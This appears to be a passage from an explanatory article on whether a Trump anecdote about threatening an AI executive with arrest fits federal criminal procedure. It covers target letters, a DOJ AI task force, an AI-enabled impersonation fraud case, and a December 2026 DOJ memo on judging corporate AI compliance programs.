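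The complaint can keep the case going only for a short time. Unless a grand jury indicts him first, the executive is entitled to a preliminary hearing on the evidence within 14 days if he is in custody, or within 21 days if he is free. Prosecutors generally have 30 days from the arrest to get an indictment. At least 12 of the grand jury's 16 to 23 members must agree that there is probable cause.

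An arrest by morning is therefore possible, but the Monday in this example goes unusually well because the crime is simple, the witness has documents and the agencies answer quickly. A fraud case based on what an executive told investors about a model could take months of work with bank records and technical experts. In the March export case, the grand jury indicted the defendants before agents arrested anyone. This order is common in white-collar cases because it lets prosecutors gather evidence before the deadlines begin.

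The official in Trump's story could have promised the executive an arrest if a warrant was ready. He could not have promised more than a few days in jail, because a judge would decide on any longer detention.

### How prosecutors usually warn a suspect

Federal prosecutors who warn people before charging them usually do it in a target letter. The letter generally identifies the subject of the investigation and often the statutes involved. Prosecutors also use it to tell the recipient that he can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, and often to warn him not to destroy documents. Justice Department policy encourages prosecutors to notify a target a reasonable time before they seek an indictment, unless the notice might lead him to flee or destroy evidence.

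Trump has received such a letter himself. In July 2023, he announced that special counsel Jack Smith had sent him one about the effort to overturn the 2020 election, giving him four days to appear before the grand jury. The grand jury indicted him on August 1. Two days later he went to a Washington courthouse, pleaded not guilty and went home.

That court date was an arranged surrender, which is common when prosecutors don't think a defendant will run. The defense lawyer and the prosecutor agree on when the client will come in, and often on what bail conditions they will propose to the judge. An executive with a well-known lawyer could reasonably expect the same arrangement. He would know the charge before surrendering and would probably be home that evening.

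The alleged warning resembles a target letter only in that the executive learned from it that he was in trouble. Prosecutors don't use a target letter to offer to drop the case if the recipient behaves better. They can make such an offer through a non-prosecution agreement, in which they agree not to bring charges if the person or company meets certain terms. Lawyers negotiate these agreements and put them in writing.

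Without an agreement, prosecutors might still charge the executive with a crime even if he had stopped committing it. They have five years to charge most federal offenses. If he committed fraud in 2026, they could charge him until some point in 2031, more than two years after Trump leaves office. His lawyers would therefore want to know exactly what the caller had promised.

### The Super Intelligence Task Force

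The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force would most naturally handle a case like this. It will pursue foreign states, international criminal organizations, and individuals or companies that use AI for fraud or other illegal purposes, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead it. Weiss said the department would also use its law enforcement tools to make sure companies have strong internal controls "so that SI technology behaves as intended". Companies that signed the White House accord agreed to something similar.

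The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases, as Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. It will set priorities and write rules for prosecuting AI crimes, and it is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force at the White House. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that the task force will absorb a unit the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The same officials will therefore prosecute misuse of AI and ask courts to strike down some state rules against it. The department did not disclose the task force's staff size or budget.

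The task force may be too new to have made the alleged call. Attorney General Todd Blanche described its role in an internal memo dated October 13. If Trump was recalling one of the incidents behind his September 14 post, the call came about a month before that memo.

The $129 million impersonation case that prosecutors announced on the same day as the task force shows how they apply old laws to AI. The three defendants allegedly used imitated voices or images on calls to trick employees into wiring money. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), each faces seven counts: one of wire fraud, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, two of aggravated identity theft, two of money laundering and one of conspiracy to launder money. Most of the counts carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove how the AI worked beyond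 its part in the deception, and they could have brought most of these charges against someone who did the impersonations without AI.

The case also moved much more slowly than the one in Trump's anecdote. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), Spanish authorities arrested the first man on June 17 and the second on August 5, and British authorities arrested the third on September 7. All three were still awaiting extradition when prosecutors unsealed the indictment on November 5. The defendants allegedly used AI to rob companies, and prosecutors did not accuse anyone of building a dangerous system. The case supports Trump's claim that existing law can punish the misuse of AI, but not his broader claim that existing law can manage the risks of developing AI.

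### The guidance of December 3

On December 3, Blanche sent federal prosecutors a nine-page memo on how to judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. A compliance program is the rules, staff and checks a company uses to try to prevent and detect lawbreaking. Prosecutors consider its quality when deciding whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. The memo creates no new legal obligations, and the Justice Department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

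Its most important point for Trump's story is about intent. Blanche wrote that using AI "does not change the elements of an offense", as quoted by Robinson (2026) in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. Unexpected behavior by an AI system does not by itself make anyone a criminal, but a company can't escape liability by handing a task to AI. Prosecutors still have to show that responsible people took part with the state of mind the offense requires, such as knowledge, willfulness or, for some offenses, willful blindness.

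Under this policy, an executive would not face arrest just because the company's model did something alarming that nobody there had expected. If this was what Trump meant by "something bad with AI", the threat of jail had no basis in the rules that his Justice Department published less than a month after the interview. That could change if the executive learned what the model was doing and let it continue.

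The memo also distinguishes poor safety work from crime. Prosecutors may find that a company's controls were deficient, but under most statutes this does not prove criminal intent. They may also give a company credit for a sensible program that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company found the problem early, fixed it and reported itself. An executive who "totally changed everything" after a call from the government would deserve less credit, since someone else had already reported the problem.

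Prosecutors will ask what the company allowed its AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it and whether the controls matched the risks. Telling an AI agent to "follow the law" isn't enough. The memo uses a very broad definition of AI from an existing statute, so these questions apply to a supermarket that uses AI to order stock as well as to OpenAI. In the Department of Justice's announcement (2026), Woodward said the guidance should give companies "predictability" about how the department will assess them.

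Prosecutors will also check whether a company's records can reliably show what its AI did and what human instructions, decisions and warnings surrounded it. Robinson notes that Blanche singled out zero data retention, under which an AI provider does not store users' prompts or the model's answers. Prosecutors are to ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks.

The department has not connected the guidance to Trump's story either, but the advice on records could matter if anyone investigates the story. By Blanche's standard, a company that suddenly changed how it used or developed AI because of a call from the government should be able to show who ordered the change, when and why.
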